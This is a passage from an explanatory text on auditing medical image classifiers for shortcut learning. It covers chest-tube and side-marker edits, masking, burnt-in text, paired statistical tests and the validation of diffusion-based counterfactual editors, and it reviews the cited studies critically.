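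For a chest tube, a good control is a line of the same length, width and brightness that doesn't follow the course of a tube. The effect of the mark is the score after the real edit minus the score after the control edit. The investigator still needs the original score to check the control. If the control edit alone changes the score a lot, the model is reacting to the editing, and the investigator needs a gentler editing method.

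Whatever fills a covered area can itself change the model's output. A black rectangle over a white letter is an extreme change, but even filling the area with the average brightness of many images can have an effect. DeGrave expected that replacing randomly chosen pixels with average values would raise the scores of radiographs without COVID-19, because it would make them more like the average radiograph, which scored higher.

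Covering works well for a letter in the corner but badly for a tube, which usually crosses the lung, because painting over the tube may also hide the faint edge of the collapsed lung. Adding a tube to a film without one is often cleaner. Generative models can make smoother edits than either method, but they can also make unintended changes.

Before any edit, the investigator should open the file, save it without changes and run the model on it, since some programs alter the brightness range when they save. They should edit the original file at full size, so that the edited image goes through the same processing as any other. They should also check that any added mark is still there after processing, because a mark that the software crops off can't affect the score.

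### Counting the outputs that change

Suppose an investigator takes 100 radiographs of healthy lungs without a tube, one per patient. The model flags six of them as pneumothorax. The investigator makes a copy of each film with a tube pasted in and another with a control line (the figures are invented):

| Version | Turned positive | Turned negative | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 6 |
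| Tube added | 18 | 2 | 22 |
| Control line added | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The usual way to analyse such counts is McNemar's test, which uses only the images whose verdict changed. If the tube had no tendency to push outputs in either direction, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 in 20 tosses is

p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004.

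The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get zero, one or two changes in the rarer direction, and the doubling allows for an uneven split in either direction. The seven changes in the control line split 4 to 3, which is as even as possible, so p = 1.

The investigator should compare the tube and line versions of each film directly, because one result being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two edits differ in effect. The model flagged 15 more films with the tube than with the line. If no film's result changed under both edits, which is the least favourable possibility, the two versions would disagree on 27 films, 21 flagged only with the tube and six only with the line. That gives p ≈ 0.006, and p would be smaller if any films changed under both edits.

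McNemar's test does not count a rise in score from 0.02 to 0.45 if the operating point is 0.50. It also misses effects that cancel out. If a mark turned 20 outputs positive and 20 negative, the test would give p = 1, although the model clearly reacts to the mark. The investigator should therefore also record the scores, if the product shows them, and compare the changes with a test for paired numbers, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

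The invented result would establish that adding a tube makes this model more likely to report a pneumothorax in healthy lungs, and that adding a similar line does not. The comparison of different patients could support that causal claim only indirectly. The result would be much weaker evidence about the model's errors in practice. Because the films had no pneumothorax, they show how a tube can cause false alarms but not how many untreated pneumothoraces the model misses. To study the misses, the investigator would erase the tube from films of treated pneumothoraces and count how many the model stops flagging.

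The harm also depends on how common tubes are. If 5% of a hospital's films of healthy lungs show a tube, 16 extra false alarms per 100 films with a tube add less than one per 100 films of healthy lungs overall. In the invented comparison of four groups of patients, the model flagged 38 of 100 healthy lungs with a real tube, compared with 22 of 100 with a pasted one here. The difference could come from fluid or recent surgery that accompanies real tubes, or from pasted tubes looking less convincing than real ones.

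A paired test can also help explain a single misread film. Suppose a healthy lung with a tube scored 0.71, erasing the tube lowers the score to 0.20, and the control edit leaves it at 0.69. The false alarm then depended on the tube, though it may also have depended on a skin fold. A missed pneumothorax without a tube is harder to interpret. Even if adding a tube turns the output positive, the investigator still has to find out why the model didn't recognise the disease itself.

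### The audit of COVID-19 models

The best-known use of swapped marks is in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks like the published COVID-19 detectors on radiographs from two combined sources. The first was a set of 408 images from scientific publications and websites, mostly of COVID-19 patients, and the second was CXR14, whose images date from before the pandemic. The main network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals.

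Heat maps often highlighted side markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and these differed in style between the sources. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to lie at the top edge of the film in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones.

The team then edited the images. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, and moved the shoulders into the top corners of another negative radiograph. They measured the change in z, the number from which the network calculates its score. The scores below are calculated from their z values.

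| Edit | z before | z after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image, marker from negative image | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Negative image, marker from positive image | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.498 |
| Negative image, shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

(The article gives the last change in z as 6.57, but its own values differ by 6.47.)

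As a control, they repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

p = (r + 1)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of random patches and r the number that moved the output further than the real edit did. For the positive image p was 0.001, so none of the 1,000 patches lowered the output as much as the marker did. For the other two edits p was 0.005, so four patches in 1,000 had a larger effect.

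These are large effects, but none of the three scores crossed 0.50. The positive image still scored as almost certainly positive, and the negative image with the new marker scored just below 0.50. A network trained on this collection may need a much lower threshold, because fewer than three in 1,000 of the images showed COVID-19. Still, the edits show only that the markers influenced the output, not that they determined it.

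Results from three edited radiographs might not apply to the rest. The later version of the study, in DeGrave's dissertation, therefore repeated the marker swap on ten positive and ten negative radiographs chosen at random from those with markers or other text. In all 20, the swap changed the output more than the average random patch did (Wilcoxon p ≈ 0.00009). The shoulder test gave an equally one-sided result on 20 negative radiographs.

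The control could have been stricter. A random patch of a radiograph is mostly grey tissue or background, so it rarely contains anything as sharp as a white letter. Swapping markers between two negative images would show how much the output changes when one sharp letter replaces another in a similar style. If the output barely changed, the marker style typical of COVID-19 images would be the likely cause of the original effect.

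DeGrave and colleagues also cropped each radiograph to its central 75%, which removed the text at the edges, and retrained the network. It did no better on images from other hospitals. The swaps indicate that the markers had mattered to the original network. DeGrave thinks the images probably contained many redundant shortcuts, such as the brightness of the image or the size of the lungs within it, and that the retrained network used those instead.

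Measuring how much an existing model relies on a mark requires running that same model on edited images, because retraining on edited images only shows what a new model can learn without the mark.

### Covered labels on limb radiographs

Paul Yi and colleagues took the retraining approach with radiographs of the arm, wrist and hand. They trained three networks to tell normal images from abnormal ones, using 40,561 images from the MURA collection, according to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*. One network received the original images, another received images with a black box over each label, and the third received only the labels. A radiologist then examined heat maps for 500 test images.

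| Training images | AUC | Heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.844 | 89% emphasised the labels |
| Labels covered | 0.857 | 91% emphasised bones and other anatomy |
| Labels alone | 0.638 | |

A network given only the labels did better than guessing, so the labels carried some information about the diagnosis. But the network given images without the labels did slightly better than the original network, which had them (p = 0.02), so attention to the labels didn't improve the original network's overall performance.

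Because these were three separate networks, their AUCs don't show how much the first one's output would change if the labels were covered. To find out, someone would have to run that network on the covered images and, as a control, on images with boxes of the same size placed elsewhere. The heat maps suggest that the effect might be large, but such maps have their usual limits.

According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning for extremity radiographs confounded by labels* (2021), Yi and colleagues could not determine which aspect of the labels confounded the model. The labels gave the side of the body and often the initials of the technologist who took the image. The initials might, for example, identify a technologist who works nights in the emergency department, where fractures are common. Swapping only the initials, and then only the letter for the side, would separate their effects.

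### Hiding the lungs

When nobody suspects a particular mark, an investigator can cover the area where the disease should be and see whether the model still detects the disease. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025), using 93,203 radiographs from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained a network on full images to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and pneumothorax, then tested it on images with the lungs blacked out and on images with everything except the lungs blacked out.

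For all five conditions, the network did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. With only the lungs, its AUC for pneumonia, atelectasis and fluid around the lung was close to 0.5 or lower.

Signs of disease outside the mask could partly explain why a network still works with the lungs hidden. A mask that follows the outline of the lungs leaves the heart visible, and may leave the fluid around the lungs visible too. Sourget and colleagues therefore also trained and tested a network with the whole rectangle around the lungs hidden. Its AUC for pneumonia was still 0.74. A simple statistical model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the network must have used other information too, although the researchers didn't establish what.

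The comparison between the two kinds of masked image is less reliable. The network was trained on full radiographs without large black areas, so its failure on isolated lungs may partly reflect how different those images were from its training data. Performance rose considerably when the team left a rectangle around the lungs instead of the exact outline, which could mean that the network uses features near the lungs or that a rectangle disrupts it less.

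Their experiment with photographs of the retina shows that a network can use the mask itself to classify images. They trained one network to detect glaucoma from images that showed only the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. When they enlarged the visible window for only one group, either the healthy eyes or those with glaucoma, the size of the window was enough to separate the groups perfectly (AUC 1.0), even at the smallest enlargement they tried.

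Sourget and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a 2017 network design that Yi's team also used and that was the main design in the COVID-19 audit. Their results are therefore recent evidence about a newer collection of images more than about newer models, and a hospital can't assume that a current product behaves the same way. But the conditions that produce such shortcuts persist. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of supplementing screening mammograms from Newfoundland and Labrador with biopsy-confirmed cases from outside collections. The presence of disease may then correlate with the source of the image, as it did in the COVID-19 data.

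### Text printed into the image

Burnt-in text is part of the image, so deleting a patient's name from the file's metadata doesn't remove it from the image. Radiographs usually carry a side marker, often with initials, and sometimes a word such as "portable" or "erect". Scanned older films may also show a name, date of birth and hospital. Mammograms carry codes for the breast and the view. Ultrasound images tend to have the most text, including patient details, the hospital, the date and machine settings, along with crosses that mark measurements.

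An image classifier can learn to recognise the shapes of this text, though it doesn't read it as a vision-language model can. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, trained networks to tell left from right. The AUC was 0.999, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm could reduce wrong side medical mistakes*, and accuracy on 292 test images was 99.7%. A network can evidently distinguish an L from an R when training rewards it.

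Small print is harder to read because most models shrink the image. A letter 40 pixels high on a radiograph 3,000 pixels wide is about seven pixels high after the software reduces the width to 512 pixels, and about three if it reduces the width to 224. At three pixels a name is illegible, but the length and position of the line of text are still visible.

A single letter on an image can reveal its source. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites a study in which only 32% of side markers were correctly placed, although the law requires them. Whether and where a marker appears can therefore vary with local habits. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 model whose heat map centred on the letter R. The paper suggests that newer machines may add the letter more often, or that hospitals in a badly affected region may have used machines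 that print it automatically. DeGrave cites a pneumonia model that used side markers to infer which hospital a patient was in.

Printed patient details could work the same way. If most people with an enlarged heart in the training data are over 70, a network could learn to raise the score when the age begins with a 7 or an 8. If men have the disease more often, an "M" could raise the score, and "ICU" could do the same for any disease common in intensive care. A hospital's name would help the network predict disease wherever some hospitals contribute more diseased patients than others. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip-fracture labels perfectly.

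Such information could help a model. In Sourget and colleagues' data, birth year, sex and beam direction alone predicted the five conditions with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. This shows how much a model could gain from these details, but not that any model has learned to read them from the printed text.

There is little evidence that classifiers use printed demographics. DeGrave and colleagues swapped side markers and other text, and Yi and colleagues covered side markers and initials, but neither team changed only a printed age, sex, ward or hospital name. The closest test is by Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues, who used breast images in *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*. Their cancer classifier's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.682 when they removed the images that contained text.

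Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues removed whole images rather than erasing the text, so that large drop may have occurred because the remaining patients were harder to diagnose. For example, the images with text may have shown larger tumours. The result also covers all text together, so it can't show whether patient details, view codes or something else mattered. Erasing the text from the same images and running the classifier again would separate the effect of the text from differences between patients.

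### Replacing the text

In a paired test for burnt-in text, the investigator makes several versions of each image: one with the text blacked out, one with another patient's details in its place, and one with meaningless characters of the same size and length. A control version has a black box of equal size elsewhere. The table uses invented average scores for an enlarged heart to show how three models might respond to radiographs of patients in their eighties.

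| Version | Model that uses the printed age | Model that responds to any text | Model that responds to black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Text blacked out | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Details of a 34-year-old | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Meaningless characters | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Black box elsewhere | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Blacking out the text lowers the score in all three models, even though only the first responds to the text's content. An investigator who ran only this test could not tell the models apart.

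Substituting another patient's details changes the name, age, sex and ward all at once. If the score changes, the investigator should change the details one at a time, keeping the number of characters the same, for instance by turning 84 into 34 and then F into M. An invented patient's details work as well as a real patient's and avoid a breach of privacy. The meaningless characters should not include digits, M or F, because the model may still respond to familiar characters.

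Retyping can also change how the text looks, so the investigator should retype the original details in the new lettering and check that the score doesn't change. If it does, the model may be responding to the typeface, which can identify a hospital or manufacturer. Printing the same details in another hospital's layout would test that directly.

Blacking out text can itself reveal which hospital an image came from. Suppose a cancer centre's software blacks out a wide strip at the top of each image, while a screening clinic's software covers two small squares. A model trained on images from both can learn to associate the wide strip with cancer. Neither Yi's team nor Sourget's tested whether boxes identify hospitals, but the glaucoma network's response to the size of its window makes the risk credible. An investigator can test for it by putting the wide strip on the clinic's images and the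 two squares on the centre's, after checking that neither covers any tissue.

If none of these versions changes the score, the printed text probably has little effect on the model for images of this kind. The model may still use the patient's age or sex, because networks can infer both from the anatomy.

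## Testing with generated images

Covering and pasting work badly for disease. To remove a pneumothorax by hand, someone would have to erase the faint edge of the collapsed lung and paint in healthy lung, with its branching vessels, all the way to the chest wall. A generative model can do this from a short written instruction. It can edit an X-ray of a treated pneumothorax to show a normal lung with the same chest tube, a combination that archives rarely contain.

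The drawback is that the editor is also a neural network trained on radiographs in which tubes accompany pneumothoraces. If it removes the tube along with the disease, the test will give the wrong result.

### How a diffusion model edits a radiograph

Most recent editors are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to real radiographs in many small steps. After t steps the image is

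xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so that in the end only noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and a text describing the original, and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

To edit an existing film, the software first finds a sequence of noise from which it can reconstruct that film. It then removes the noise again, guided by a different text, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest radiograph. Because the noise came from the original film, most of the patient's anatomy should reappear.

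The software also exaggerates the effect of the text. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and the software combines the predictions:

ε = ε_without + w(ε_with − ε_without).

A large w makes the requested change more reliable, but it also strengthens anything else that went with those words in the training data.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by using two masks that mark parts of the image. The software applies the formula with w = 15 inside the edit mask, which outlines the pneumothorax. Outside that mask, it uses only the prediction without text, so the surroundings can adjust and no seam appears. After every step, it restores the original image inside the keep mask, which outlines the tube. Where the masks overlap, the keep mask takes priority, so a trace of the pneumothorax may remain directly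 behind the tube.

The editor works on a compressed version of the whole image and then reconstructs it, so even the pixels under the keep mask may not come back exactly as they were.

### Removing the pneumothorax and keeping the tube

Pérez-García and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 487,680 chest radiographs from three public collections. They used it to simulate three kinds of shift, which are differences between an imaging model's training data and the patients it is later used on. The chest-tube test simulates a manifestation shift, a change in how a disease appears or in what accompanies it.

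The study used CANDID-PTX, a collection in which only 1% of the images show a tube without a pneumothorax. The real test set had 16 such images. Editing added 628 more (629 in the article's table), after a separate model discarded edits in which the change in the image did not match the change in the text.

An acquisition shift is a change in how or where the images were taken. To simulate one, the team followed the design of the COVID-19 audit by DeGrave's group. They trained a classifier on positive films from a Spanish collection and negative films from a Boston hospital. They then removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 Spanish films but left side markers and other traces of the source in place.

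Each test also included a comparison model that had less opportunity to learn the shortcut. The COVID-19 comparison model learned from positive and negative films from the same Spanish source. The pneumothorax comparison model learned from a different collection and had to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
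| COVID-19, two sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, comparison model | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, comparison model | 93.7% | 81.7% |

None of the edited films should show the disease, so an accuracy of 17.9% means that the pneumothorax classifier flagged about 82% of them. Failed edits could explain some of these results, but the comparison model flagged only about 18% of the same films. Even if every one of those still contained a pneumothorax, about 64 percentage points would remain, which reliance on the tube explains well.

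The comparison models are useful but imperfect controls. A model that tends to answer "negative" would do well on the edited films, which are all meant to be negative, whether or not the edits had worked. To rule this out, the investigator needs to know how many of the same films the comparison model flagged before editing. A comparison model could also be insensitive to a flaw in the edits that affects the first model. Radiologists could read the edited films and say directly whether the pneumothorax was gone.

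The third simulation was a population shift, a change in the patients. It tested two models that outline the lungs, which many systems do before looking for disease. One model was trained on a small set of mostly healthy patients and the other on a large, mixed set. The team used the editor to add abnormalities to healthy films, then measured the overlap between each model's outline and the correct one with the Dice score, which is 100 for a perfect match.

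| Test images | Mostly healthy training set | Mixed training set |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) added | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 | 88.1 |

The first model's score fell more, but it also started higher. On the edited images the two models' scores differ by at most 2.3 points, so this is much weaker evidence of a blind spot than the pneumothorax result. Some of the drop in both models may come from edits that moved the edge of the lung, which would make the original outline wrong for the edited image.

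### How editors inherit the association under test

Pérez-García and colleagues also tried LANCE, an older method that uses a text instruction and no mask. When they used it to remove a pneumothorax, it could remove the chest tube too. This happens because films described as normal in the training data rarely contain a chest tube, so moving an image towards "normal" also moves it away from tubes.

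Removing the chest tube along with the pneumothorax can hide the shortcut the investigator is looking for. Suppose a classifier responds only to tubes. The investigator asks the image editor to remove the pneumothorax, the editor removes both, and the classifier's score drops from 0.90 to 0.05. The classifier appears to have recognised the disease, but its score dropped only because the tube was removed.

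Letting software draw the masks doesn't solve the problem. DiffEdit, a method that automatically selects the area to edit, produced masks that often included the tube and had a Dice score of only 18.4 against hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax. Someone who knows which association is suspected has to mark what must stay. That is harder when two structures overlap, as they often do on a radiograph, because it flattens the chest into one plane.

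The largest of these methods' reader studies found that an image editor can also make a sound model look faulty by adding something nobody requested.

### Adding one disease and watching the other scores

In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added disease to normal films. Their editor combines RoentGen, a generator trained on radiographs from a Boston hospital, with a general-purpose image editor. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a film, then removes the noise, guided by a prompt such as "hernia". It uses no masks, so any part of the film can change.

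To check the edits, the team added each of eight findings separately to 100 normal films, which gave 800 images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 without knowing the prompts. (The article elsewhere calls both board-certified.) They found the requested condition in 89–99% of cases for six of the findings, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, and the team dropped those two from the later tests.

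The readers judged 745 of the 800 images realistic, or 93%. That figure is less reliable than it sounds. The readers could write notes about anything that looked artificial, and the team converted these notes into a yes or no, so an image apparently counted as realistic if its reader made no complaint. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of real films as controls may have made the results optimistic. It could also have made them look worse, since readers who expect fakes may find fault even with a real film. Only one reader judged each image, so the study can't show how often two readers would agree.

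The team then tested four existing models. Two came from TorchXRayVision, a public software library, one trained on four collections and the other only on CXR14, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. The other two, Google's ElixrB and a model called Ark+, are foundation models, which are trained broadly so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Each normal film had six edited copies, each with one added finding. The team recorded how far every score moved, in percentiles of that model's scores across the whole collection, and took the median.

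In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for the others. The effect was strongest in ElixrB, whose pneumonia and edema scores changed by 58 to 75 percentile points. It was weakest overall in Ark+, but adding a lung mass still raised that model's other scores by 20 to 58 points. The effect was smaller in the NIH-only model than in its counterpart trained on all four collections. Both foundation models tended to report edema whatever the editor had added.

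Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut to another, perhaps because sicker patients tend to have several. The conclusion is plausible, but the editor often added findings that the prompt didn't ask for. When the prompt was edema, 92% of the images also showed an enlarged heart, which makes medical sense because heart failure causes both. But an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images for every other finding, and edema appeared in 46% of the images meant to show only an enlarged heart.

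A higher enlarged-heart score on a generated hernia image may be correct, because the image may also show an enlarged heart. In an invented example, a perfect detector gives 0.05 to normal hearts and 0.90 to enlarged ones. If 40% of the hernia images also show an enlarged heart, its average score rises from 0.05 to 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.39, even though it doesn't use the hernia as a shortcut.

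The median is a better choice here. In the same example it stays at 0.05 because most of the hearts are still normal. A large rise in the median would need another explanation, but the editor might have slightly enlarged nearly every heart, with the readers noticing only the clearest cases. Cooke and colleagues compared the models' outputs with how often the readers saw each pair of findings together, but a film-by-film comparison would be stronger. It would use only the edited films on which readers see a normal heart and check whether the heart score still rises.

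Some pairs of findings are less open to this objection. The readers mostly did not see unrequested conditions that were medically unrelated to the requested one, so a rise in the hernia score after adding edema is harder to explain as a correct answer. But percentiles can exaggerate the importance of such a rise. Hernias are rare and most films probably score close to zero for them, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 could move a film past thousands of others and still leave it far below any sensible operating point.

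The universal rise in edema scores may have a simpler cause. Edema makes the lungs look hazy, and an editor that slightly blurs the whole film might do the same. The test compared untouched films with edited ones, so it can't separate the effect of the added disease from the effect of the editing itself. Running the same normal films through the editor with a prompt for a normal chest would have separated the two.

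### Retraining on edited images

Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on real NIH films and 136,000 generated ones. Each cell of the table shows the AUC of the public NIH-only model, followed by that of the new model.

| Finding | NIH | Boston | Spain | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.76 → 0.81 | 0.89 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.72 → 0.77 |
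| Fluid around the lung | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.86 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.91 | no data |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.58 → 0.59 |

The new model improved on most findings, although it became slightly worse at detecting lung masses in Boston and Spain. It is less clear that it improved because it relied less on shortcuts. On the NIH films, the biggest improvements were for edema and hernia, which appear on only 268 and 191 of the 64,628 real films the team used. Thousands of generated examples would help with rare findings even if the model had not been using shortcuts. The generator had also learned from Boston films, so the new model indirectly benefited from a second hospital's data. A fairer comparison would train the same network by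 the same procedure, with and without the generated images.

On edited films, adding one finding now had much less effect on the other scores. But the new model had trained on images from the same editor, using the readers' counts to label findings nobody had requested, so it may have learned to correct for changes the editor tends to make. It also tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, because each training image had been given only one disease. Many real patients have several, so anyone using this method should retest the model on real films with more than one disease.

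### Editing a recorded fact instead of a sentence

A prompt such as "edema" doesn't specify the rest of the image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes RadCF, a system that instead edits an X-ray using a short list of recorded facts: the patient's age and sex, the view (the direction of the X-ray beam), and whether there is fluid around the lung. RadCF uses the X-ray and these facts to work out the noise that would produce the image. It then changes one fact, keeps the noise and the other facts the same, and generates the image again.

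Xing and colleagues tested whether such edits can reveal a shortcut by deliberately introducing one. They trained ten classifiers to detect fluid on films where fluid was associated with a particular view, and strengthened the association for each successive classifier. Then they changed only the view and counted how often the classifier's answer about fluid changed. The rate was 11% with no introduced association and 47% with the strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so there was little sign of the shortcut in the usual measure.

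The 11% matters as much as the 47% because it is the rate at which answers change without a planted shortcut. Those changes could occur because some scores lie close to the operating point or because the edit disturbs the fluid. The second cause is plausible because, after a view edit, a separate checking classifier's output matched the original record about fluid in only 72.6% of cases, though some of the mismatches would be the classifier's own errors. An investigator who measured a change rate of 20% in a commercial product, with no unbiased model for comparison, could not tell whether the product had a mild shortcut or the edits were poor.

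Adding films with the view changed to the training data kept the rate at 11.5% under the strongest association, compared with 59.3% without them. (That untreated figure is higher than the 47% in the first experiment, so the two probably come from different runs.)

RadCF can also remove or add medical devices, which makes it relevant to chest tubes. According to a classifier used to check them, 72.9% of these edits succeeded. Failed edits make the measured effect smaller than the real one. If removing a tube would really change 40% of a model's answers, and the 27.1% of edits that fail do nothing, the investigator will see only about 29% of answers change.

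An editor that uses recorded facts can still inherit associations from its data. RadCF assumes that nothing outside its list affects both the listed facts and the image, but Xing and colleagues say that real data probably violate this assumption. For example, patients too ill to stand are imaged in a different view and have more monitoring leads. If leads aren't on the list, an editor asked to change the view may add or remove them as well.

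*An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) describes InstructX2X, an editor that again takes written instructions but automatically limits where it changes the image. It learned from pairs of films of the same patient taken at different times. To map where an instruction has the most effect, it compares the noise predicted with and without that instruction. It multiplies this map by a rough outline of where the disease usually appears, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The outlines cover only eight findings, so for anything else, such as an unusual device, only the noise map limits the edit.

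Their most useful contribution for an investigator is a measurement of unrequested changes in the edited films. They used one network to estimate the patient's race from each edited film and another to estimate age, then compared the estimates with the records. Perfect agreement would score 100.

| Images | Race (AUC × 100) | Age (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real films | 99.6 | 88.8 |
| InstructX2X | 97.7 | 82.8 |
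| InstructX2X without local editing | 96.2 | 82.0 |
| RadEdit | 80.3 | 48.2 |
| RoentGen | 53.2 | 18.6 |

An edit that changes a patient's apparent age confounds a test of disease, because classifiers can respond to age. But the comparison puts the older systems at a disadvantage. RoentGen received only text, not the patient's film, so it had no age to preserve. RadEdit received the same rough outlines as InstructX2X instead of masks drawn for each film. InstructX2X kept most of its advantage without local editing, so that advantage probably comes more from the paired films it was trained on. Min and colleagues write that radiologists' assessments confirm the system's clinical validity, but they report no such assessments.

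### Letting the classifier's answer guide the edit

All of these tests begin with a suspected feature. Without one, an investigator can have software search for changes to the image that alter the classifier's answer, then ask a doctor what changed.

The most thorough example is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, in which DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, two of them from smartphone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The team trained two generative models for each classifier, one for ordinary photographs and one for images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. Each model learned to make two versions of a picture, one that the classifier would label benign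 and one that it would label malignant, while changing as little else as possible.

Comparing two opposite edits controls for side effects common to both. If the generative model always makes the skin slightly smoother, for example, the difference between the two versions won't include that smoothing. The comparison doesn't control for a side effect that occurs in only one direction.

The team discarded pairs that did not change the classifier's answer or that contained visible flaws. Two dermatologists then separately reviewed thousands of images in random order, without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw.

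Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and dermatologists also treat it as a warning sign. But one classifier, ModelDerm, did not treat it as a sign of malignancy in dermatoscope images, which it had not been trained on. The dermatologists also found differences in the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which have no obvious relevance to a diagnosis.

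These are good hypotheses with some support, because the classifier's answer changed between the images in each pair. But several features may change in the same pair, and the dermatologists' counts don't separate their effects. DeGrave and colleagues also point out that a feature's count depends on how many pictures it applies to, how easily a dermatologist notices it, and the generative model's tendencies. Someone could test the effect of colour balance by changing it alone, which takes seconds in ordinary photo software.

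Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that the approach could readily apply to radiology and pathology. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes MoPaDi, a diffusion tool that does something similar for cancer tissue slides. Getting access to the classifiers may be a greater obstacle for hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues trained each generative model together with the classifier, and had to leave out several well-known systems because the developers would not share them.

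*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a generative model. The researchers object that explaining one network with another makes it hard to tell which of them is responsible for the result. Their method starts with images that the classifier calls diseased. It covers parts of each image and runs the classifier again to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that answer. To explain a negative answer, it takes the most similar positive image and shifts the brightness of a small patch in the negative image towards that of the pixels found in the positive one. If the answer doesn't change, it shifts the brightness further or enlarges the patch.

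The better version of the method changed the classifier's answer for 85% of 560 brain scans originally called tumour-free, while keeping the images close to the originals. It changed the answer for 67% of 277 skin images. Generative methods could change more of the skin results, but often by turning the picture into a different one.

If such a classifier misses a visible tumour, the investigator can limit the patch to the tumour and find out how much brighter it would have needed to be for the classifier to detect it. A small increase suggests that the classifier nearly detected the tumour. If a patch of the same size in healthy tissue works just as well, the classifier isn't relying on anything specific to the tumour. The investigator can't use this method to tell whether a chest tube or a skin fold caused an error, because it alters brightness values and doesn't draw recognisable objects.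 Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Checking the editor before trusting the test

As with manual edits, the easiest check is to make a change that should have no effect, in this case by running each film through the editor without requesting an edit. Xing and colleagues then measure how similar the two images are, and they also reverse an edit to see whether the original comes back. For an investigation, the imaging model's output is the better measure, because a change too faint for a similarity score or a radiologist to detect may still affect it. For a closer control, the editor can replace an area of healthy lung with other healthy lung.

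Next, blinded readers should view edited and real films mixed together, without knowing the proportions, and say separately what each film shows and whether it looks artificial. If they call 7% of the edited films artificial, that figure means little without the rate for real films. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* reports a similar comparison, in which eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones. A realistic edit can still be invalid, for example if it unintentionally removed a chest tube.

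The readers' list of findings therefore matters more than their opinion of how realistic the films look. It should cover whatever usually accompanies the edited feature, such as tubes, leads, heart size and fluid. Software can estimate age, sex and view on many more films, but it may have learned the same associations as the editor. Any film with an unrequested change should go into a separate group instead of the main result.

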